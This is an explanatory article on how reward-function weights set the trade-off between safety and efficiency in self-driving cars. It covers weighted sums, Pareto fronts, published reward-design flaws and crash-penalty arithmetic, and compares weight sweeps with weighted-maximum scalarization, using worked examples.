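# Tuning reward weights to set the trade-off between safety and efficiency in self-driving cars

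## What a driving reward function is and what its weights do

A reward function for a self-driving car is a formula that scores each short step of driving with one number, high for good driving and low for bad. It usually adds up several terms, such as one for distance covered and one for collisions, each multiplied by a weight. The weights set how much a collision counts relative to lost time, so they strongly influence whether the car drives briskly or cautiously. Engineers tune the weights by changing them, measuring how the car then drives, and looking for a setting that balances safety and efficiency acceptably.

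The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The program's rule for turning what the car observes into what it does (brake, steer, change lane) is its policy. After every step the reward function gives out a number, the reward. The rewards of a whole drive add up to the return, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Most researchers also shrink later rewards a little with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

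G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ...

The shrinking can be slight. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a policy by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves. With their steps of 0.3 seconds and γ of 0.999, a reward 20 seconds ahead, at the end of a training episode, still counts for about 94 percent of its value.

### The weighted sum

The reward at each step is most often a weighted sum:

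R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + ... + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is one term and each w is its weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that current driving models typically use this form. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and counts more papers that add the terms without weights than with them. These findings hardly conflict, because an unweighted crash penalty of 100 is the same as a penalty of 1 with a weight of 100, and the designer chooses the 100 in both cases.

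A small invented example shows what the numbers do. Score a ten-minute drive by four terms: plus 1 for each kilometre covered, minus 1 for a crash, minus 1 for each hard braking, and minus 1 for each second of high jerk. (Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes; passengers feel it as a lurch.) Two policies are on offer, with these averages per drive:

| | Brisk policy | Calm policy |
|---|---|---|
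| Kilometres | 8 | 6 |
| Crashes | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Hard brakings | 3 | 1 |
| Seconds of high jerk | 10 | 4 |

With weights of 1 for progress, 1,000 for crashes, 0.5 for hard braking and 0.1 for jerk, and no discount, the brisk policy has an average return of 8 − 1 − 1.5 − 1 = 4.5. The calm policy has a higher one, 6 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 4.9. If the crash weight is cut to 100, the returns become 5.4 for brisk and 5.08 for calm, so the brisk policy is now ahead. The switch happens at a crash weight of 500. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is ahead here, because multiplying all four weights by ten also multiplies both returns by ten.

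Published reward functions have the same structure but more terms. Rowe and colleagues list twelve adjustable numbers, and their "careful-driver" setting uses coefficients of 3.0 for collision, 0.05 for comfort and 0.0025 for progress. Comparing these coefficients requires knowing how often each term applies. The progress term applies at every step while the car moves along its lane, adding 0.0025 per second. A collision is penalized once, by 3.0 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is 4.0, which equals the progress reward for about 27 minutes of driving.

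### Training a policy and running a planner

Weights sit in two different places, and the cost of changing them depends on which.

The weights in a training reward shape the policy while it learns. Changing them afterwards changes the old policy's score but not how the car drives, so the engineer has to train again to get different driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) needed 32 hours on one graphics processor to reproduce an earlier driving policy, and 22 hours once they had found better training settings. At 22 hours each, training ten weight settings would take more than nine days on a single machine. Their own largest run took a week on eight processors. Rowe and colleagues needed 24 hours on eight processors, but their policy takes the weights as an input, which is one way to avoid retraining.

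A planner, by contrast, is a program that compares possible paths for the next few seconds, several times a second, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Its cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts such a planner on top of a learned driving model, which it leaves unchanged. The planner starts from the path the model proposes and several alternatives (braking, accelerating, moving sideways), and adjusts each one to lower a cost with nine weights. It then discards any path that would pass within five centimetres of another road user's predicted position, and the car follows the remaining path with the lowest cost. Changing a weight means editing a number and rerunning the tests, which takes time but requires no training.

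The weights are so easy to change that this can even be done during a drive. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) had a language model choose planner weights, on a scale of 1 to 10, from a short description of the situation. They tried two settings in a simulated merge from a ramp where another car would not give way. With a collision-risk weight of 8 and a speed weight of 3, the car yielded safely but was slow to get back up to speed. With a collision-risk weight of 5 and a speed weight of 7, it crashed. Switching from the cautious setting to the assertive one after the car had merged avoided both problems. One simulated merge is only a demonstration, but the planner and the road were the same throughout, so the different outcomes came from the weights.

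### From weights to driving

The engineer sets the weights but cares about what the car does on the road. Weight space is the set of all possible weight settings, with one axis for each weight. Outcome space is the set of all possible test results, with one axis for each outcome measure, such as crashes per trip or minutes per trip. Each weight setting leads to a policy, and each policy's results are a point in outcome space.

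Changing a weight rarely changes outcomes in proportion. In the invented example, doubling the crash weight from 600 to 1,200 has no effect because the calm policy earns the most reward at both values, while raising it from 450 to 550 cuts crashes by four fifths. With thousands of possible policies, the jumps get smaller but need not be even. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a power station, where doubling the reward for electricity will not, in general, double the output.

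One also cannot infer a planner's priorities from its weights. In Hu and colleagues' planner, the weight on near-contact with other road users is 25 and the weight on progress is 1. But progress contributed the most to the total cost in 94 percent of the calculations made while the car was moving, because the terms have different units and most moments involve no near-contact.

Raising a weight can also move an outcome in the wrong direction. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. The reward was 1 for getting there, minus a safety weight λ each time any vehicle braked hard or fell below 15 metres per second. They tried λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 5,000 runs for each value. For two of the simpler planners,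 the share of runs with an unsafe event did not fall steadily as λ rose, and the curve had a kink at λ = 2. Their explanation is that a more cautious car stays on the road longer before it finishes its lane changes, and so encounters more unsafe situations. Consistent with this, hard brakings per kilometre fell as λ rose at those points. The planner was reducing the events penalised at each step, while the test counted runs with any unsafe event.

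Engineers therefore can't work out the right weights without testing, and have to tune them in a loop. The engineer sets the weights, obtains a policy by training or by rerunning the planner, tests it on a fixed set of trips, compares the outcomes with those of earlier settings, and chooses the next weights. According to Hayes and colleagues, the designer usually watches the behaviour, adjusts the reward if something looks wrong, and stops once the behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process" and object that an acceptable policy may be far from the best one available, and that a designer who has tried only a handful of settings can't tell whether it is.

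### Dominated policies and the Pareto front

Comparing outcomes is easy when one policy is better at everything. Suppose three weight settings have led to three policies, again with invented numbers:

| Policy | Crashes per 100,000 trips | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 19 |

Policy B dominates policy C because it has fewer crashes and shorter trips, so there is no reason to use C if no other objectives matter. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026), a paper on self-driving trucks, defines one policy as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one.

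Policy A is safer and policy B is faster, so neither dominates the other. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no available policy dominates. Moving from A to B saves four minutes per trip and adds three crashes per 100,000 trips. Tuning is meant to find this trade-off, but measuring it doesn't show whether it is worth making.

The front depends on which planners are available. If a new planner achieved 2 crashes and 15 minutes, it would dominate A, B and C, and they would no longer be on the front.

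### Where safety and efficiency conflict, and where they do not

Safety and efficiency conflict because a car that drives slower and leaves larger gaps has more room to stop but arrives later. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that risk rises as soon as a stationary car starts to move, which it must do to be useful.

Hu and colleagues removed the progress term from their planner, which amounts to setting its weight to zero. Over 36 simulated routes, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the average share of a route completed also fell, from 75 to 58 percent, and average speed dropped by about a third. They warn against reading the lower collision count as better driving, since a stalled car may never reach the danger. Even so, collisions per kilometre driven fell by three quarters.

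Safety does not have absolute priority over efficiency, either. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that buyers will accept only so much delay for safety, and that a car known for arriving five minutes later than its competitors would lose riders. They add that driving much more cautiously than humans do can itself be dangerous, and their own reward treats very slow driving on a freeway as a safety violation. Past some point, then, more caution adds delay without improving safety.

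Safety and efficiency can also improve together when the current policy is dominated, usually through better engineering. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared simple planners with one that infers how aggressive each driver is from the other cars' movements and tracks how uncertain those estimates are. This planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half, which the simple planners could not match with any choice of weights. Hu and colleagues got a similar result on 220 routes when they added their planner, a radar-based speed limit and smoother braking to the learned model. Route completion rose from 56 to 72 percent, and collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62.

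It is harder to say how much today's cars could still improve on one objective without giving up another. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores recorded moments of self-driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with other road users, and reports that only 43 of them, or 0.23 percent, were undominated. In a large set of moments with three scores each, usually only a few are undominated. A moment on an empty road can also dominate one in a traffic jam where no policy could have done better. The figure therefore doesn't show that the cars could nearly always have done better on all three scores at once. A fair comparison would test different policies in the same situations.

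Careful tuning therefore starts with choosing the objectives and checking that each term rewards what it should. The team then varies the weights and plots the outcomes, which traces the front, though weighted sums can miss some of its points. If each trial takes a day of computing, the team needs a search method that uses few trials, or a single policy that accepts any weights as input. It also has to test whether the measured differences are real, and consider whether some requirements would work better as fixed limits or priorities than as weights. Someone must then choose one point on the front for the car to use, and who should choose is a separate question. Many teams set their weights by hand and skip most of these steps, which is sometimes reasonable.

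## Choosing and checking the objectives before tuning

A weight only changes how much a term counts, so tuning can't add a missing term or change what a badly chosen one measures. If a reward function has no comfort term, two policies that differ only in how roughly they drive get the same return at every weight setting, so tuning can't favour the smoother one.

Raising the weight on a reward term that measures the wrong thing produces more of the wrong behavior. Jaeger and colleagues found this problem in the reward function of Roach, a popular learned planner for the CARLA driving simulator. One term rewards the car for matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a stopped car gets the term's full reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many training runs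 eventually got past this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights. Lowering the term's weight would also have reduced the reward for driving, because the same term rewards both driving and waiting.

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe a similar fault on a road blocked by a stationary obstacle, where a human driver would wait. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reward function subtracts 0.1 for each second of delay and 10 for a crash. After 100 seconds, the penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for hitting the obstacle. Doubling the crash penalty only delays this point to 200 seconds. They conclude that changing the weights may ease the problem but doesn't fully solve it. Their own reward function has no penalty for running out of time, and it penalizes the car for getting dangerously close to things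 before it touches them.

### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight checks for such faults, most of which can be done without a training run.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a driving habit instead of an outcome, with no argument that this is harmless |
| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the other earns more |
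| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even at a crash rate people would reject |
| Loopholes | Trained policies have a bad habit that the reward pays for |
| Missing terms | An outcome people care about is absent |
| Doubled terms | Two terms charge for the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the policy looked good |
| Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions are not written down |

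Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, and for nine of the ten they had to write to the researchers to get a full description of the problem. All eight teams that explained how they had designed their reward had used trial and error.

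### Listing the outcomes

Most reward functions leave out some of the things that matter in a drive. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. The later review by Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers that left out comfort, and none that dealt with fuel or running costs.

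Li and colleagues warn that adding terms to the reward function makes tuning harder and can give the policy conflicting signals. They advise defining success for the particular driving task and keeping only the terms needed to judge it. Parking needs terms for final position and heading, while a motorway merge mostly needs terms for safety and interaction with other cars. The full list is still useful in testing, where an extra outcome measure adds little work and can show what the shorter reward function leaves out.

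Even an obvious reward term can measure its intended outcome badly. For example, a progress term might reward the share of the route covered. If one policy always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, both average 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second policy, as would most commuters. Changing the term's weight cannot separate the two policies, but adding a bonus for arriving would.

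Overlapping terms are harder to spot. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both penalize the same dented bumper, so an engineer who means to penalize a crash by 100 may in effect penalize it by 130. The engineer can't drop either term, because repair costs also cover ordinary wear and the collision penalty also covers injured people. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the car itself, then dropping the last part.

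### Separating outcomes from hints

A policy learns slowly if it gets feedback only from crashes and arrivals, because both are rare. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, and thought that two more arguably did. Examples included rewards for overtaking and keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes and turning the steering wheel.

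Each of these hints is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over for an unpredictable pedestrian. Li and colleagues note that combining a lane-centring reward with safety rewards can make a car trail slow traffic indefinitely. Knox and colleagues advise specifying "how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

The distinction matters for tuning because it can be worth giving up some of one outcome to get more of another, such as burning a little more fuel to avoid a crash. It is never worth accepting more crashes for better lane-centring, but a weighted sum treats both trade-offs the same way.

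It is possible to give hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation a score Φ, for example minus the distance left to the destination, and at each step adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward. With no discount (γ = 1), a car that drives in a circle comes back to the score it started with and gains nothing. Over a whole trip the additions sum to the last score minus the first. If the designer gives every ending the same score, that sum is the same for every policy, so the hints speed up learning and leave the ranking alone. None of the eight shaped reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with a guarantee of this sort, or even with a clear separation between hints and outcomes.

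Jaeger and colleagues removed most of the hints instead. In each step, their car earns the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive. Only 100 points are available per route, so waiting at a green light earns nothing. They compared this reward with Roach's, which has more hints, on a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for infractions. When each policy update used 256 samples, Roach's reward scored 34 points and the simple reward 21. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because the car stood still on many routes. Li and colleagues still consider adding hints, known as reward shaping, worthwhile until a better method is found, provided that designers examine the side effects. Recording the reward from hints separately, as Knox and colleagues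 recommend, lets an engineer see whether a higher return came from better driving or from more hints.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. The reward published with the CARLA simulator is an extreme case. It gives 1 point per metre and, according to Knox and colleagues, subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, driving half the way and wrecking the car scores about 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

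Passing this check doesn't make a reward function safe. A penalty can be large enough to make a certain crash worse than parking and still be far too small for a crash that is merely possible. Knox and colleagues therefore look for the indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. If p is the share of trips that succeed and the rest end in a crash,

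G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

and therefore

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

A distance is easier to judge than a probability. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose a car scores 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 50 for getting only halfway, and 0 for staying parked, and loses 100 points if it crashes. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. At that rate, the car completes one trip for every two crashes and covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, or one crash every 10 km. The penalty of 100 looks severe beside a reward of 100, but a car that crashes once every 11 km would still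 score higher on average by driving than by staying parked.

If the company will accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km, then p/(1 − p) + 0.5 must equal 50,000, so p/(1 − p) is 49,999.5. Since parking earns nothing, p/(1 − p) is also the size of the crash return divided by 100. The crash drive must therefore return −4,999,950, and because it has already earned 50 points, the penalty has to be 5,000,000. When reward is proportional to distance and parking earns zero, dividing the crash penalty by the reward per kilometre gives the accepted distance per crash directly. Here that is 5,000,000/10 = 500,000 km.

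The two published reward functions that passed the parking check did badly on this check. One, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put its returns at 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until time ran out and −10.1 for a crash. That gives p = 0.83, which means one crash every 110 metres, because a crossing is only about 20 metres long. The figure for the other function was about one crash per kilometre. By their rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than these teenagers'. The calculations assume speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error.

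The same arithmetic applies to newer reward functions. In Jaeger and colleagues' design, a crash subtracts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. They defend this by noting that a crash also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it could still have earned. This deters crashing at the start of a route, where the car loses up to 101 points, but with one percent of the route left it loses only 2. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives 0.25 points for each waypoint and varies the collision penalty between cars. At 10 metres per second the highest penalty is 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. Ignoring small terms for alignment and movement, a car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes at that speed still scores higher than a parked one.

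In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards other than Knox and colleagues' checks. They objected that searching for loopholes by hand is impractical in something as complex as traffic, and suggested starting from software that generates dangerous scenarios automatically.

### Putting the terms on a common scale

Crashes are counted, delay is measured in minutes and jerk in metres per second cubed, so a weight has to convert units as well as express importance. This is why the weights of the planner in the previous section gave a misleading picture of its priorities.

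One remedy is to scale every term to run from 0 to 1. Abouelazm and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper, then gave each term at priority level i a weight of βⁱ⁻¹, with β below 1. If β is 0.5, progress and driving risk at level 1 get a weight of 1, staying near the centre line and the desired speed at level 2 get 0.5, and comfort at level 3 gets 0.25. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward function produced 21 percent fewer collisions on average than the ones they compared it with. They had also added the new risk term, so the improvement can't be attributed to scaling alone.

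Scaling makes the weights easier to interpret, but it doesn't determine how large the crash penalty should be, because a crash counts once while other terms add up at every step. Abouelazm and colleagues score crashes and arrivals separately from the other terms, using a weight they tuned by experiment. A crash at top speed scores −1 and a good arrival +1, both multiplied by that weight. Changing the weight changes how much these two endings matter relative to the steps before them, but one top-speed crash always cancels exactly one good arrival.

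Pricing each term in money gives the weights a meaning outside the reward formula. A death is the hardest term to price, but governments already have a figure for it, the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated effective March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the current official US figure for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* also points to an official value for travel time, so delay can be measured in dollars too.

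All the figures in this example are invented except the value of a life. If one crash in 200 kills someone, the average crash costs $71,000 in deaths. Injuries and damage add $9,000, making the penalty $80,000. If each kilometre driven is worth 50 cents to everyone involved, after costs, driving breaks even at one crash per 160,000 km. A company that wants the break-even point to be one crash per 500,000 km has to explain why a crash should cost $250,000. It may have good reasons, such as lost public trust. A penalty in dollars is easier to debate than a weight of 5,000,000.

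Some outcomes are hard to price. To price a passenger's fright at late braking, for example, somebody has to find out what people would pay to avoid it. In 2021 Knox and colleagues knew of no driving study that used money as its objective, though the truck study by Pathare and colleagues, described in a later section, now does.

The remaining option is to take over a formula that other researchers already use. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic, scores the path that a planner proposes for the next four seconds. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out its second version, and *DriveWLA* (2026), a paper from October 2026, still uses the same formula:

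score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The four multiplied terms measure whether the car avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. The terms in brackets measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), smooth continuation of the car's earlier motion (HC) and consistency between successive plans (EC). *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while the added terms can make up for one another. Full progress can therefore compensate for some discomfort, but not for running a red light. The planner is not penalised for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same one. Cao and colleagues added this filter to allow for faulty labels and for sensible violations, such as crossing into the opposite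 lane to get round an obstacle.

This formula passes the parking check easily. A car that stays put, with no progress and full marks for everything else, scores 11/16, or 0.69, and one that causes a serious collision scores 0. But the best possible score is 1, so the indifference point is p = 0.69. A planner that drove perfectly in 69 percent of scenes and crashed in the other 31 percent would match the parked car's average. That 31 percent is progress's share of the total weight, 5 out of 16. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) also gives the older version of the formula, in which the weights added up to 12 and the tolerated crash share was 42 percent.

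This may do little harm when the formula is used to rank planners, since a planner that crashes in 31 percent of scenes won't rank near the top. It matters more when the formula becomes a training target. Li and colleagues describe recent work that uses a predicted version of the older score as the reward. A shared formula makes results comparable, but someone still has to choose its weights.

### Crash penalties too large to learn from

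Researchers keep choosing small crash penalties, even though a strict one only takes a larger number, because a beginner crashes constantly. Even well-trained policies can be far from the standard. The simulated drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed about once every 30 minutes, which at 40 km/h is one crash per 20 km. Under the reward function worked out above, such a car would earn 200 points and then lose 5,000,000, so its best policy is to stay parked. That is the right choice for such a car on public roads, but a car that stays parked in a simulator gathers no experience and never improves. Jaeger and colleagues kept their crash penalty at 1 so that the car would not lose out by starting to drive early in training.

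Knox and colleagues reply that the leniency can be temporary. The designer sets the true penalty at the level people would accept, starts training with a much smaller one, and raises it to the true value as the policy improves. The final reward function then ranks policies as intended. They also suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using the safe kind of hint.

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) used a ramp of this sort for a car that drives on rough ground. It raised the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving linearly over the first 2 percent of training, to keep the policy from learning to stand still. Two real vehicles then covered 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. The ramp was one of many design choices, so this result doesn't show how much the ramp contributed. *CORAL* (2026) changes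 its weights between training stages and phases in the penalty for running red lights from stage 2. Its bonus for reaching the goal also grows at each stage, by 40 percent of the base amount. Unless the crash penalty grows at least as fast, a higher risk of crashing becomes worth taking to reach the goal as training goes on.

A ramp can raise the crash penalty only as fast as the policy improves. At 10 points per kilometre, driving is worthwhile only while the penalty is less than ten times the average number of kilometres between crashes. For a policy that crashes every 20 km, that limit is 200 points, 1/25,000 of the target penalty. Near the target, rare crashes make the return noisy. At one crash per 500,000 km, only one 10 km trip in 50,000 ends in a crash, but that trip loses about 5,000,000 points, while the others earn 100 each. The standard deviation of the return is then about 22,000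 points per trip, which makes small improvements in driving hard to detect. This is one reason some teams set a fixed limit on crashes instead of penalizing each one.

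## Tracing the trade-off by varying the weights

Once the reward terms measure the right things, a sweep is the simplest way to find out how much efficiency is lost by making the car safer. The engineer tries a series of values for one weight, usually the one on safety, and keeps the rest of the reward function fixed. The engineer then tests the resulting policies on the same trips, plots safety against efficiency and removes the dominated policies. The remaining points estimate the Pareto front, though the sweep may miss some policies on it.

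### Four policies, three of which a sweep can find

Suppose only four policies are available, each with a safety score and an efficiency score from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented, and higher is better). The safety weight is w and the efficiency weight is 1 − w.

| Policy | Safety | Efficiency | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.55w |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.30w |
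| C | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 + 0.14w |
| D | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 − 0.15w |

None of the four policies dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. With a safety weight of w, A and B tie when 0.40 + 0.55w = 0.60 + 0.30w, which gives w = 0.80. B and D tie at w = 0.556. A scores highest when w is above 0.80, B when it is between 0.556 and 0.80, and D when it is below 0.556.

C does not have the highest score at any weight. It beats B only when w is below 0.375, and it beats D only when w is above 0.655. It comes closest to the highest score at w = 0.556, where it scores 0.738 and both B and D score 0.767.

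When the safety weight is swept from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the settings from 0 to 0.5 all lead to D, 0.6 and 0.7 lead to B, 0.8 is a tie, and 0.9 and 1 lead to A. An engineer who stopped at 0.5 might conclude that the safety weight has no effect.

### The ratio of weights is a rate of exchange

Moving from D to B gains 0.20 of safety and loses 0.25 of efficiency, or 1.25 points of efficiency per point of safety. Moving from B to A gains only 0.05 of safety and loses 0.20 of efficiency, or 4 points of efficiency per point of safety. A move increases the reward only if the efficiency lost per point of safety is less than w/(1 − w). At w = 0.7 this limit is 2.33, so the reward rises with the move from D to B but falls with the move from B to A.

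The same trade-off rates explain why C is never the best policy. Moving from D to C loses 1.9 points of efficiency per point of safety gained, but moving from C to B loses only 0.6. Any weight that justifies moving to C therefore also justifies moving on to B.

On a plot with safety on the horizontal axis and efficiency on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). The policy with the highest weighted sum is the last one this line touches as it moves up and to the right. As w rises, the line steepens from flat, and the last policy it touches changes from D to B to A. It is never C, because C lies below the straight line from D to B. At C's safety level, that line has an efficiency of 0.725, and C reaches only 0.66.

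On a convex front, meaning one without dents, each additional unit of safety requires giving up at least as much efficiency as the one before. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argued geometrically that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only if it is convex. They also explained why evenly spaced weights still give unevenly spaced results on convex fronts. Each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, and the slope may change slowly in one place and quickly in another.

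Following distance is a simple example. Suppose a car stays g seconds behind the car in front, the risk is 1/g and the penalty for delay is g. With a safety weight of w, the reward −w/g − (1 − w)g is highest when g² = w/(1 − w). Gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds then need safety weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.94. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 adds one second, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.94. Multiplying the ratio w/(1 − w) by the same factor at each step works better, because doubling it always lengthens the gap by 41 percent.

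### Dents, coarse steps and clusters

When a sweep leaves a gap between two policies, the steps may have been too large. If C had an efficiency of 0.73, it would lie just above the line from D to B and would be the best policy at weights between about 0.545 and 0.565, but a sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss it. The engineer can check for a missed policy by trying the weight at which the two neighbouring policies tie, here 0.556. If the best policy at that weight scores no higher than B and D, no policy lies above the line between them, and finer steps won't help.

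That check assumes that training or planning finds the best policy for each weight and that the reward terms match the outcome measures. Problems often arise from the second assumption. Weiss's student report, *Learning Reward Functions for Optimal Highway Merging*, varied two weights for a car merging from a ramp into a lane with another car in it. The reward function gave a bonus of 30 to 70 for merging, a penalty with a weight of 10 to 100 for merging close to the other car, and a penalty of 1 for each step on the ramp. The many combinations of weights produced a few clusters of behaviour.

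Weiss then replaced this reward function with a weighted sum of the two cars' positions and the chosen action. The results were more evenly spread and the front was much better. With a planner that modelled the other car as slow, one well-balanced policy from the original reward function merged after 11 cells of road on average, while its counterpart from the new function merged after 8.2 cells and left more room. The road and the possible manoeuvres were the same, so the original policies had been dominated. Weiss attributes the clusters to sudden jumps in the original reward function. The planner also modelled the other car as slower than it was in the tests, so its optimal policy was not necessarily the best one in the tests. Both the reward function and the planner therefore limit how well a sweep can trace the best trade-off.

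### Minimising the largest shortfall

A different formula can find C. Take an ideal point, here (1, 1), and measure how far each policy falls short of it on each objective. Multiply each shortfall by its weight, and judge the policy by the larger of the two products. The best policy is the one for which this number is smallest. With weights of 0.63 for safety and 0.37 for efficiency, the results are:

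| Policy | Weighted safety shortfall | Weighted efficiency shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.032 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| B | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| C | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| D | 0.189 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

These weights select C. They are inversely proportional to C's shortfalls of 0.20 and 0.34, so multiplying each shortfall by its weight gives the same value. Weights that select A, B or D can be found in the same way. Over the full range of safety weights, this method selects D below 0.531, C from 0.531 to 0.667, B from 0.667 to 0.857, and A above 0.857.

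But the weights no longer set how much efficiency makes up for a given loss of safety. At the weights in the table, raising B's safety from 0.90 to 0.99 would leave its score at 0.148, because its efficiency shortfall alone determines the score. A policy can even tie with one that dominates it. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) breaks such ties by adding a very small multiple of the plain sum of the costs.

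They compared this weighted maximum with the weighted sum on four robot planning problems, drawing 200 random weight settings for each method. In the simplest problem, a robot chose a path around two obstacles, trading off a short path against distance from the obstacles. Even there, the weighted sum failed to find many of the compromises under any setting. In the driving problem, a car shared a three-lane road with a human driver, with objectives for heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. In the other two problems, a robot chose its path from a network of 1,000 points. Each cell in the table gives the weighted sum's result first and the weighted maximum's second.

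| Problem | Distinct solutions | Largest gap in the front | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 9 / 17 | 0.49 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| Driving | 22 / 29 | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Network, total closeness to obstacles | 11 / 40 | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Network, closest approach to obstacles | 6 / 10 | 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.80 |

Coverage is a form of hypervolume, the volume of outcomes dominated by the solutions found. The weighted maximum did better on every measure, but its gains in coverage and the number of solutions were smallest on the driving problem. Still, the largest gap in the driving front shrank by almost half, which matters if the compromise a team wants lies in that gap.

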